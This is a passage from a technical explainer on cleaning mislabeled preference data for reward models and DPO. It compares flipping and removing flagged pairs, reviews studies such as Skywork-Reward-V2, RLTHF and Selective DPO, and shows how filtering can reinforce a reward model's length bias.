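Flipping flagged labels leaves a lower error rate than removing the flagged pairs only if the share of false flags among flagged pairs is smaller than the share of missed errors among unflagged pairs. This condition is hard to meet. If a filter flags exactly as many pairs as there are wrong labels, the number of false flags equals the number of missed errors. When the filter flags less than half the dataset, the flagged group is the smaller one, so false flags make up a larger share of it than missed errors do of the rest. In that case, flipping can produce the lower error rate only if the filter flags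 fewer pairs than there are wrong labels.

The rules also apply to each part of the flagged list. Suppose the 5,000 most suspect pairs in the example have a precision of 90% and the other 15,000 have a precision of 50%, which still averages 60%. Flipping the 5,000 corrects 4,500 labels and spoils 500, while flipping the other 15,000 spoils as many labels as it corrects. Flipping the 5,000 and removing the 15,000 leaves 8,500 errors in 85,000 pairs. This is the same 10% error rate as after removing all 20,000, but with 5,000 more pairs.

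In tests, precision has been both above and below 50%. When Okabe and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in their crystal data, their method flagged 27.8% of the comparisons with about 38% precision. Removing the flagged comparisons would have lowered the error rate to about 13%, while flipping their labels would have raised it to about 27%. Collaborative Reward Modeling flagged 40% of the pairs in a dataset where 40% of the labels were flipped, with 83% precision. Removing the flagged pairs would have lowered the error rate to 11%, while flipping their labels would have lowered it to 14% and left a dataset two thirds larger than removal would.

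Flipping every label in a list of flagged pairs helps if more of the labels are wrong than right, counting near ties as neither. Min and colleagues used influence functions to rank suspect pairs, and people judged 47 of the top 100 mislabeled. Flipping all 100 would still have helped if at least seven of the other 53 were near ties, since at most 46 labels would then have been right.

### Counting the lost data

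The error rate doesn't account for the extra data that flipping keeps. A rough formula that accounts for both is that n pairs with random errors at a rate e are about as informative as (1 − 2e)² · n pairs without errors. It applies best to close comparisons. By this measure, the 100,000 pairs in the example are worth 36,000 clean ones before any are removed or flipped. The table varies the precision and keeps everything else the same.

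| Flag precision | Errors after removal | Errors after flipping | Clean-pair value after removal | Clean-pair value after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 28,800 | 13,000 |
| 40% | 15% | 24% | 39,200 | 27,000 |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 51,200 | 46,200 |
| 80% | 5% | 8% | 64,800 | 70,600 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4% | 72,200 | 84,600 |

Flipping beats removal once precision exceeds about 70%, although it leaves more errors than removal in every row. Removal beats leaving the data alone only above about 34% precision, well above the 20% at which it starts to lower the error rate.

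These values probably overstate the benefit of flipping. Correct labels that a filter flags tend to resemble each other, so flipping them can teach the model a consistent mistake. The extra information from flipping may also be small in practice. In simulations with clear-cut flips, Luo and colleagues estimated the direction of the parameters no better when they reversed labels than when they only downweighted them.

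### Asking for a second opinion

A developer can relabel pairs using a reward model alone. The developer trains the model, scores every pair, and flips the labels of pairs whose margins fall below a threshold, as Wang and colleagues did with the lowest tenth of HH-RLHF. Flipping takes almost no compute once the developer has the margins. But nothing checks the model, so any pair it confidently misjudges ends up with a wrong label.

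It is safer to use the model only to pick pairs for a second opinion, from a person or a different model. The flagged pairs then have the new judge's error rate on them, r, compared with p if the developer leaves them alone and 1 − p if the developer flips them. In the example, a judge who is right 90% of the time would leave 2,000 errors among the 20,000 flagged pairs and 10,000 in the whole dataset. That is the same 10% error rate as after removal, but the developer keeps all 100,000 pairs.

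Even a judge who errs on 30% of the flagged pairs does better than flipping, which leaves 40% of them wrong. The judge should not see the recorded label or the model's score, since either could influence the answer. Flagged pairs are harder than average, so a judge's accuracy on random pairs is likely to overstate the judge's advantage over flipping.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used second opinions in filtering 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by language models. They then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the pairs they kept.

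The work had two stages. The first covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what users would want from a response, and how to judge this particular pair.
2. Human annotators check some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They can consult language models on other points, but they make the final judgment. Pairs with their labels are called gold pairs. If an annotator cannot tell which response is better, the pair is dropped.
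3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labeled by language models, called silver pairs, and test it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the program retrieves up to eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. It retrieves fewer for pairs that the model gets right, down to one when the model is very confident.
5. Several language models judge the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each model answers more than once, and the program combines all the answers into a new silver label.

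The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage checked every label, and the language models judged only the pairs whose labels it disagreed with. The researchers trained a separate reward model on gold pairs alone. A pair stayed in the dataset if this gold model agreed with its label and either the best reward model or the language models did too.

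Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, labeling the 20,000 flagged pairs in the earlier example a second time would cost $2,000 to $14,000.

### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the procedure mattered by varying a single round of the first stage and comparing average scores on reward model benchmarks. Using only language models as judges added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points. Scores were 0.9 points higher when the language models were shown similar gold pairs than when they judged without them.

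In another test, human labels alone made little difference: annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had the descriptions, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and language models too. Each set of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets of pairs before relabeling already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is therefore probably real, but the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may not be.

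Liu and colleagues also had different judges relabel the gold pairs and measured how often they matched the gold labels.

| Judge | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These rates show how much the quality of a second opinion matters. In the earlier example, a judge who errs on 25% of the flagged pairs would leave an error rate of 13%, better than flipping but worse than removal. A judge who errs on 7% would leave 9,400 errors in 100,000 pairs, or 9.4%, slightly lower than the rate after removal, without losing any data. The comparison somewhat favors the combined methods, because the annotators who produced the gold labels used language models themselves.

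### What had vetted the flipped pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental model on the 26 million pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the model trained without the flipped pairs, and scored higher on all seven.

The discarded pairs had failed checks by models that learned, directly or indirectly, from carefully verified human labels, so this result does not justify flipping any pair that an ordinary reward model rejects. Liu and colleagues tested these checks by asking people to judge random samples of the kept and the flipped pairs. For comparison, they repeated the test with two of Skywork's earlier reward models as the filter.

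| Filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier reward models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models combined | 86% | 92% |

The last column gives the precision of the flips. With the best and gold models combined, 8% of the flipped labels were wrong, compared with 14% of the kept ones, so flipping met the strict condition for a lower error rate than removal. If the same rates held for all 40 million pairs, adding the flipped pairs would lower the error rate from 14% to about 12% and make the dataset about 50% larger. With the earlier reward models, 40% of the flipped labels and 29% of the kept ones were wrong, so removal would have been better.

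If these figures held for the whole collection, people would reject about 41% of the original labels. That seems high, even for data produced mostly by language models. Some of the rejected labels may be for pairs whose two responses are about equally good.

An experiment on an earlier version of the dataset compared flips with and without human guidance. In the version without it, the best reward model and the language models did all the filtering and never saw a gold pair. These are the average benchmark scores after eight rounds:

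| Training data | Without flipped pairs | With flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 | – |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Flipped pairs added 4.0 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it. Without guidance, they lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements, including the first. Arithmetically, this is roughly the result to expect from flips that are right only a little more than half the time.

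Flipping also adds training data, so the gain does not come purely from corrected labels. But the extra data alone can't explain the gain, because adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously verify the flipped pairs, and that these may contain preferences few people share.

### RLTHF: flipping first, then targeted labels

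Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, flipped labels with much less vetting. They trained one reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and flipped every pair it gave a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They treated the new labels as correct in all their experiments.

As a check, they trained language models with DPO on the original and the flipped labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the outputs with those of the model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. On the summaries, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could be due to chance with 4,000 test prompts.

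Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but a higher win rate does not prove it, because RW-DPO also raised win rates while identifying flipped pairs no better than chance. The flips closest to zero probably contributed little. In Wang and colleagues' validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 54% of the recorded labels near zero, so flipping them would make slightly more labels wrong than it corrects.

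The main purpose of RLTHF is to label a dataset with little human effort. It works on a random quarter of the data:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by margin.
3. They keep the labels of pairs with high margins and flip those of pairs with strongly negative margins.
4. Human labels go to the doubtful pairs in between, starting at the cut for flipping. Each round covers 4% of the pairs.
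5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs with higher margins. A setting called the back-off ratio controls how many doubtful pairs to leave out.
6. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With labels for 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each label on a selected pair raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries.

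A second test started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini and ran for five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Xu and colleagues found that retraining a reward model on its own corrections barely improved it. Adding human labels to the rest of the data without other changes also had almost no effect. A few thousand corrected pairs have little influence among tens of thousands of others, some of which contain the same mistake. The human labels helped when the researchers repeated the corrected pairs and left out doubtful ones, but too much repetition hurt. They recommend repeating the corrected pairs less as human labels accumulate.

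These results probably overstate what real annotators could achieve. The "human" labels came from the flipped datasets, where labels had already been changed to agree with a reward model's scores. Another reward model can learn such labels more easily than the originals. This would help explain why the final model reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF, when Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model matched only about 70% of the original labels.

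### Removal by a single reward model

*When Data is the Algorithm* tests the simplest form of removal. It scores five open DPO datasets with FsfairX, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, and removes every pair in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. This removed 20 to 30% of the pairs in four of the datasets and a smaller share in the fifth, which pairs working code with deliberately buggy code.

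A Llama and a Qwen model were trained on each dataset before and after the flagged pairs were removed. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks that cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, after removal | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
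| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

All ten averages rose slightly, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although the models trained on fewer pairs. Checking the labels with a more independent model might produce larger gains. FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback, which shares many pairs with TuluDPO, so FsfairX had already learned some of the labels it was checking.

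The study did not try flipping the contradicted pairs. Removing them was probably better, because people agreed with only 57 to 61% of the flips proposed by Skywork's earlier public reward models.

A stricter filter did worse. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, removing only the contradicted pairs raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. Many of the pairs with smaller differences were evidently still useful for training.

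Removal can also change which topics a dataset covers. The researchers combined all five datasets into a new mixture. A version filtered only by reward scored 51.7 with Llama and 57.8 with Qwen, below unfiltered TuluDPO. The same filter had improved TuluDPO, so the likely cause is the combination of pairs in the mixture.

A second version was also filtered by prompt quality and difficulty. It beat TuluDPO on average but followed instructions less well, and it contained a smaller share of information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The researchers put back about 20,000 pairs: 17,000 on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, some with prompts of only average quality. The average rose from 54.2 to 56.0 with Llama and from 60.5 to 62.1 with Qwen, and both models followed instructions better than with TuluDPO.

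## Hard but correct pairs that filters discard

Any filter that removes pairs by score will also remove some correctly labeled ones. Scores measure only how well a model's prediction matches the recorded label. The match is equally poor whether the label or the model is wrong, so mislabeled pairs and hard pairs both have high losses and low margins. Better models reduce this confusion, but even a perfect model could not eliminate it.

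### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately anyone can detect a flip from one label, even if they know the pair's true margin d. When flips are as likely as not, the lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. The best possible test calls a label flipped whenever it contradicts the true reward, and unflipped labels contradict it at exactly this rate.

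The true reward describes what people tend to prefer, so an unflipped label that contradicts it is not a mistake. At a reward margin of 1, 27% of honest judgments favor the response with the lower reward.

Flip rates are usually well below 50%, which makes a contradiction weaker evidence of a flip. Take d as positive and let e be the flip rate. A contradicting label is then either a flipped majority judgment or an honest minority judgment, and the chance that it is a flip is

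1 / (1 + exp(−d) · (1 − e) / e)

This exceeds one half only when d is greater than log((1 − e) / e), which is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 pairs at each margin with that flip rate.

| True margin | Contradicting labels that are flips | Contradicting labels that are honest | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 124 | 302 | 29% |
| 1 | 146 | 215 | 40% |
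| 2 | 176 | 95 | 65% |
| 3 | 191 | 38 | 83% |

At a true margin of 1, removing every label that contradicts the margin would discard 215 honest judgments to catch 146 flipped labels. In a cleaner dataset, contradicting labels are probably honest up to a higher margin, which is 2.94 when 5% of labels are flipped.

These thresholds don't apply directly to the margins of a reward model trained on the noisy labels. With 20% random flips, no response can win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons, so a perfectly fitted model's margins stay between -1.39 and 1.39. A true margin of 3 becomes 1.22, and a true margin of 1 becomes 0.57. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this shrinkage by randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF. A small reward model's average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and a larger model's halved at about 33%.

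Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues' proof guarantees it only if every true margin exceeds roughly log n, where n is the number of pairs. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so every margin would have to exceed about 12. At a margin of 12, an honest annotator would choose the less popular response about once in 160,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of the pairs are close calls, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

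Collecting labels from more people helps identify the more popular response. At a true margin of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, a single label favors that response 64% of the time, and the majority of five labels does so 75% of the time. At a margin of 3, the figures are 77% and 92%. More votes can therefore give the pair a better label, but no number of votes can settle whether the first label was a flip, because that would remain uncertain even if the true margin were known.

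Asking the same annotator again is more informative about the first label. Suppose people have stable preferences and each answer has a 20% chance of being flipped. A contradicting label at a margin of 1 then has a 40% chance of being flipped. This rises to 73% if the annotator chooses the other response the second time, and falls to 15% if the annotator repeats the first choice. Real preferences are less stable than this calculation assumes. In the small repeat study described earlier, participants chose the same side only 68% of the time.

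### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the hardest pairs should go even if their labels are right, because they are beyond what the model can learn. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the loss of every pair in the half it did not see.
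3. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six models and three held-out losses per pair.
4. Average the three losses and keep the half of the dataset with the lowest averages.
5. Train the final model on these pairs with DPO, starting with the easiest.

Before building the method, they checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model's margin stayed above 0.4. Four models, each trained on ten subsets of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order. Average held-out loss gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, and takes much less compute. But a stable ranking does not show that the labels are right, since a mislabeled pair would also be learned late in every run.

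The main experiment used UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. In the second row, a reward model chose which labels to flip.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, length-corrected | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| DPO with label flipping | 13.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 24.9 |

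Gao and colleagues report a gain of 9 to 16 points over ordinary DPO. Some of this gain comes from longer responses, a tendency they acknowledge. After correcting for length, the gain is 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. They took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so the training settings may differ.

A second comparison used the same settings across four models and two datasets, and training on only the easy pairs again beat training on all pairs. Sorting the easy pairs worked about as well as shuffling them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. In Collaborative Reward Modeling, by contrast, sorting the data accounted for much of the improvement.

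To test whether the hard pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, high-quality dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so the researchers conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the drop. But if 30% of these labels had been wrong, flipping would have left 70% wrong, and performance would have dropped too. The test suggests that most of the hard pairs had correct or arbitrary labels, but errors could still have been common among them.

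The experiment on model size is better evidence that many of the pairs were hard rather than wrong. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen 2.5 models on the same dataset, sorted from easy to hard, and measured where performance peaked. The 3-billion-parameter model did best with 64% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model with 71%, and the 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. A larger model can learn difficult distinctions that a smaller one can't, but there is no obvious reason it would benefit from wrong labels. Even so, the hardest fifth of the data lowered the largest model's performance.

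The experiments on flipping and model size used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. A reward model's scores can reflect only the improvements it detects. If the hard pairs train a model to do careful arithmetic but the judge's scores depend mostly on style, removing those pairs will seem harmless.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to two things. Mathematics pairs are often among the hard ones that the method discards, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational form that the benchmark does not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Llama 3 8B lost 6 points on the same benchmark, while a Qwen and a Gemma model lost less than 3.

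Gao and colleagues also printed a few pairs from different points in the ranking of the Argilla dataset. Around the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard. One asked for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs had wrong labels. In one, a user wants punctuation added to a travel headline. The rejected response adds it, while the response labeled as preferred describes the scenery at length. They show only three pairs per level, but if the pattern is general, errors make up a larger share of the pairs removed by a small cut than by a 50% cut, which also discards many correct pairs.

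### The case for training on hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They keep only the 10% of pairs with the lowest DPO margins, as scored by a separate model already trained on preferences. They reason that easy pairs, which have large positive margins, barely affect training.

However, their ranking starts from the most negative margin, so on a noisy dataset it would select many flipped labels first. The method therefore seems suited only to fairly clean data.

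They tested it by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on four datasets. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Lowest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training on a random tenth of the pairs worked nearly as well as training on all of them for three datasets and better for the fourth, so these datasets contain a lot of redundancy. Choosing a tenth made up of hard pairs instead added about one point.

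Qi and colleagues also tested a version of Selective DPO, which did no better than random selection on any of the four. But they kept only 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept half and found that keeping too little hurts. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting pairs by the model's margin and a reward model's uncertainty, not by held-out loss, so they may have tested a different method.

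Their results for reward models show more clearly that hard pairs can help. On the Skywork data, training on the lowest-margin tenth raised accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions from 69% to 78%, while a random tenth lowered it to 64%. Answering these questions correctly often depends on noticing subtle differences between responses. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 84% to 61%, but a random tenth did almost as badly, at 63%, so most of the loss came from using less data.

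The two studies measure difficulty with different models. In Selective DPO, a pair is hard if models like the one in training can't predict its label after learning from half the dataset. Qi and colleagues use a model that has already learned many preferences, and a pair with a low margin under that model may still be learnable by another.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a related conflict between two selection rules that had each improved training in earlier work. One chooses pairs with large margins from a reward model, and the other chooses pairs with small DPO margins from the language model itself. The rules often disagree about a pair, but they can be combined. If a separate reward model gives a large margin in favor of the label and the language model does not yet predict that label, the pair is probably both correct and useful.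 The reward model can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model labeled a wrong answer as preferred, while the language model's implicit reward was higher for the correct one.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. They call a pair difficult if its two responses have similar quality ratings. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two ratings and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Results worsened as the gap shrank. They suspect that when two responses are similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

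Their method, MixDPO, first trains the model with DPO on the clearer pairs. For the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, it then trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Pang and colleagues report better results than ordinary DPO on three benchmarks judged by language models. This approach makes sense for near ties. If both responses are good, an arbitrary label does little harm because the model can learn from either. But if the preferred response is bad, because both are bad or the label is reversed, the model learns to imitate a bad answer.

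Hard pairs also differ from near ties. Two answers to a sum can receive very different ratings because one is off by a single digit, yet a small model may be unable to tell which one is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps between GPT-4's ratings for pairs with low held-out loss overlapped heavily with the gaps for pairs with high held-out loss, so a rating gap is a poor guide to how hard a pair is for a model.

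### Signals that separate hard from wrong

Researchers met this problem earlier in image classification. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built datasets in which they knew which images were hard and which were mislabeled. They made images hard by leaving only a few examples of a class, by making the images in a class more varied, or by altering images to make them less clear to a trained classifier. They then replaced up to 40% of the labels in some classes with random ones. Loss rose and confidence fell for both hard and mislabeled images.

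Forouzesh and Thiran found a signal that responds to errors but not to hardness in the network's internal representation of each image. As training proceeds, hard images move closer to the average of their class, while mislabeled images often don't, because they look different from the rest of the class. The method combines the distance to the class average halfway through training with the share of training epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label. The table compares this method with discarding the half of the images with the highest loss.

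| What made images hard | Hard images kept, loss cut | Hard images kept, combined method | Errors removed, loss cut | Errors removed, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class | 3% | 61% | 69% | 46% |
| Varied class | 38% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Unclear image | 46% | 77% | 82% | 68% |

Discarding half of the images at random would have kept about 50% of the hard ones. The loss cut kept fewer, and far fewer for rare classes. The combined method kept many more but missed more errors. Adding up each image's loss over all of training worked well for varied classes and unclear images. It kept about 70% of the hard images in both groups and removed 63% of the errors for varied classes and 97% for unclear images. For rare classes, it kept only 12% of the hard images, so a filter that has done well on common kinds of data can still fail on rare ones.

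The distance to a class average has no direct equivalent for preference pairs, because the preferred responses to unrelated prompts may have nothing in common. A filter can instead compare a pair with similar pairs, much as SelectiveRM does with ratings, but a pair on a rare topic has few similar pairs.

Gao and colleagues found that pairs that are hard for a larger model are usually hard for a smaller one too, while larger models can learn some pairs that smaller ones can't. A developer could therefore also look for mislabeled pairs by comparing held-out margins from a small and a large model. If the margin is negative for the small model and positive for the large one, the pair is probably hard but correctly labeled. If both are negative, the label is more suspect. Gao and colleagues did not test this as a way to find errors. They did find that ranking the data with a 3-billion-parameter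 model helped a 7-billion-parameter model less than its own ranking did, so a small model's list of hard pairs is not a good basis for removing data from a larger model's training set.

When no automatic signal is reliable, people have to look at the pairs. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video with sound, whose first training stage used labels from Gemini. For hard pairs, where the two clips were similar in quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human judgments on only 60% of 200 sampled pairs. The researchers therefore had annotators label all 9,146 hard pairs and note which aspects of the clips decided each choice.

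Training also required a written assessment of each pair, which Gemini supplied. The researchers kept an assessment only if it was in the right format, agreed with the human verdict, and gave the preferred clip higher scores on the aspects the annotators had named. This left 4,436 assessments, fewer than half the number of pairs. The filter probably removed many of the hardest pairs, even though people had already labeled them.

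Expert review is most useful when there is a correct answer that ordinary annotators may miss, as with the long sum and the Filipino translation. It is less useful on questions of taste, where an expert only adds another opinion.

### Annotators with unusual but sincere judgments

Some developers filter annotators instead of pairs, which can remove a whole point of view. RE-PO, for example, estimates a single reliability for each annotator, so it can't distinguish unusual preferences from carelessness. An annotator who sincerely prefers the less popular response in 40% of pairs would get a reliability of about 0.6. At a margin of −1, their label pushes the model with a strength of 0.09, compared with 0.50 for an annotator whose reliability is 0.9.

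A different approach is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings chosen at random

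A value well below 1 means the annotator treats prompts on the same theme alike, and a value near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent annotators would therefore make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. The paper reports that this filtering changed the majority judgment of whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

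The appendix gives separate counts from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of consistent annotators reached a different majority judgment on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts. If so, removing only the inconsistent annotators would have changed about 11% of the judgments.

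It is also doubtful that the formula measures carelessness. Suppose annotators rate two prompts about privacy, one asking how to turn off location sharing and the other how to secretly track a partner's phone. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme, while one who rates both 90 has none. The first has probably read the prompts more carefully, but anyone who judges each theme case by case like this gets a value near 1, the same as someone who answers at random. This could also explain part of the 13-point difference, since people who rate every prompt on a sensitive theme as harmful count as consistent. The paper does not show whether filtering by this measure produces better reward models.

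The annotators' scores on the measure formed a continuous range, with no clear split between good and bad annotators. Demographics, political views and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. A cut at the median is therefore arbitrary, and it removes half the annotators.

Repeating identical items is a fairer test, because someone with unusual but settled views will give the same answer again. The paper recommends repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The test can't detect people who consistently misunderstand the instructions, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

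Repeats are also better for judging individual answers than for excluding people. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated, so a strict rule would exclude most annotators. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a real preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Those ratings are worthless as training data, but the same person may have firm and consistent views about other prompts.

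## How cleaning can strengthen the reward model's own biases

Losing correct pairs does the most harm when those pairs have something in common. Suppose a reward model favors long responses. Its scores will contradict many correct labels that favor a short response, so a filter that removes disagreements will discard the pairs that could correct this bias. A model trained on the remaining pairs then learns the same bias again, from data with less evidence against it.

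### An example with length

In a hypothetical dataset, the longer response is better in 1,000 pairs and the shorter one is better in another 1,000. In each group, 10% of the labels are wrong. The reward model picks the better response in 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, independently of the labeling errors.

The model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong. Where the longer response is better, they agree on 855 correctly labeled pairs and 5 mislabeled ones. Where the shorter response is better, they agree on 360 correctly labeled pairs and 60 mislabeled ones. Removing every pair on which they disagree therefore leaves 1,280 pairs.

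| | Before cleaning | Disagreements removed | Disagreements flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 2,000 | 1,280 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels, all pairs | 10% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Wrong labels where longer is better | 10% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Wrong labels where shorter is better | 10% | 14% | 60% |
| Labels favoring the longer response | 50% | 71% | 77.5% |

Removal halves the overall error rate but raises it among pairs where the short response is better. Across the dataset, 135 of the 720 removed labels were wrong, a flag precision of 19%, which is above the noise rate. Among pairs with a better short response, only 40 of the 580 removed labels were wrong, or 7%. By the rough formula for the value of noisy pairs, this group was worth 640 clean pairs before the cleaning and 214 afterward.

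Removal also makes the model more confident. In the original data, the model scores the longer response higher in 1,550 pairs, and the label agrees in 915 of them, or 59%. Training on all 1,550 would lower the model's confidence in these predictions toward 59%. After the cleaning, the label agrees in every remaining pair of this kind, so no opposing labels limit the margins. A second round with the same model would find no disagreements, but only because the first round removed them. This feedback may be one reason a model that filtered its own data did worse than two models that exchanged theirs.

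A model trained only on these 2,000 pairs would be unlikely to learn to favor length, because the original labels favor the longer response in exactly half of them. Real datasets are less balanced. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response was preferred in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. Part of the imbalance is legitimate, since a longer response often contains more of what the user asked for.

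*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows how a reward model learns even a slight bias in the labels. In its example, annotators who would normally split evenly on a pair choose one response 53% of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly gives that response a margin of log(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12. More data with the same bias would not remove that margin.

### RM-Bench

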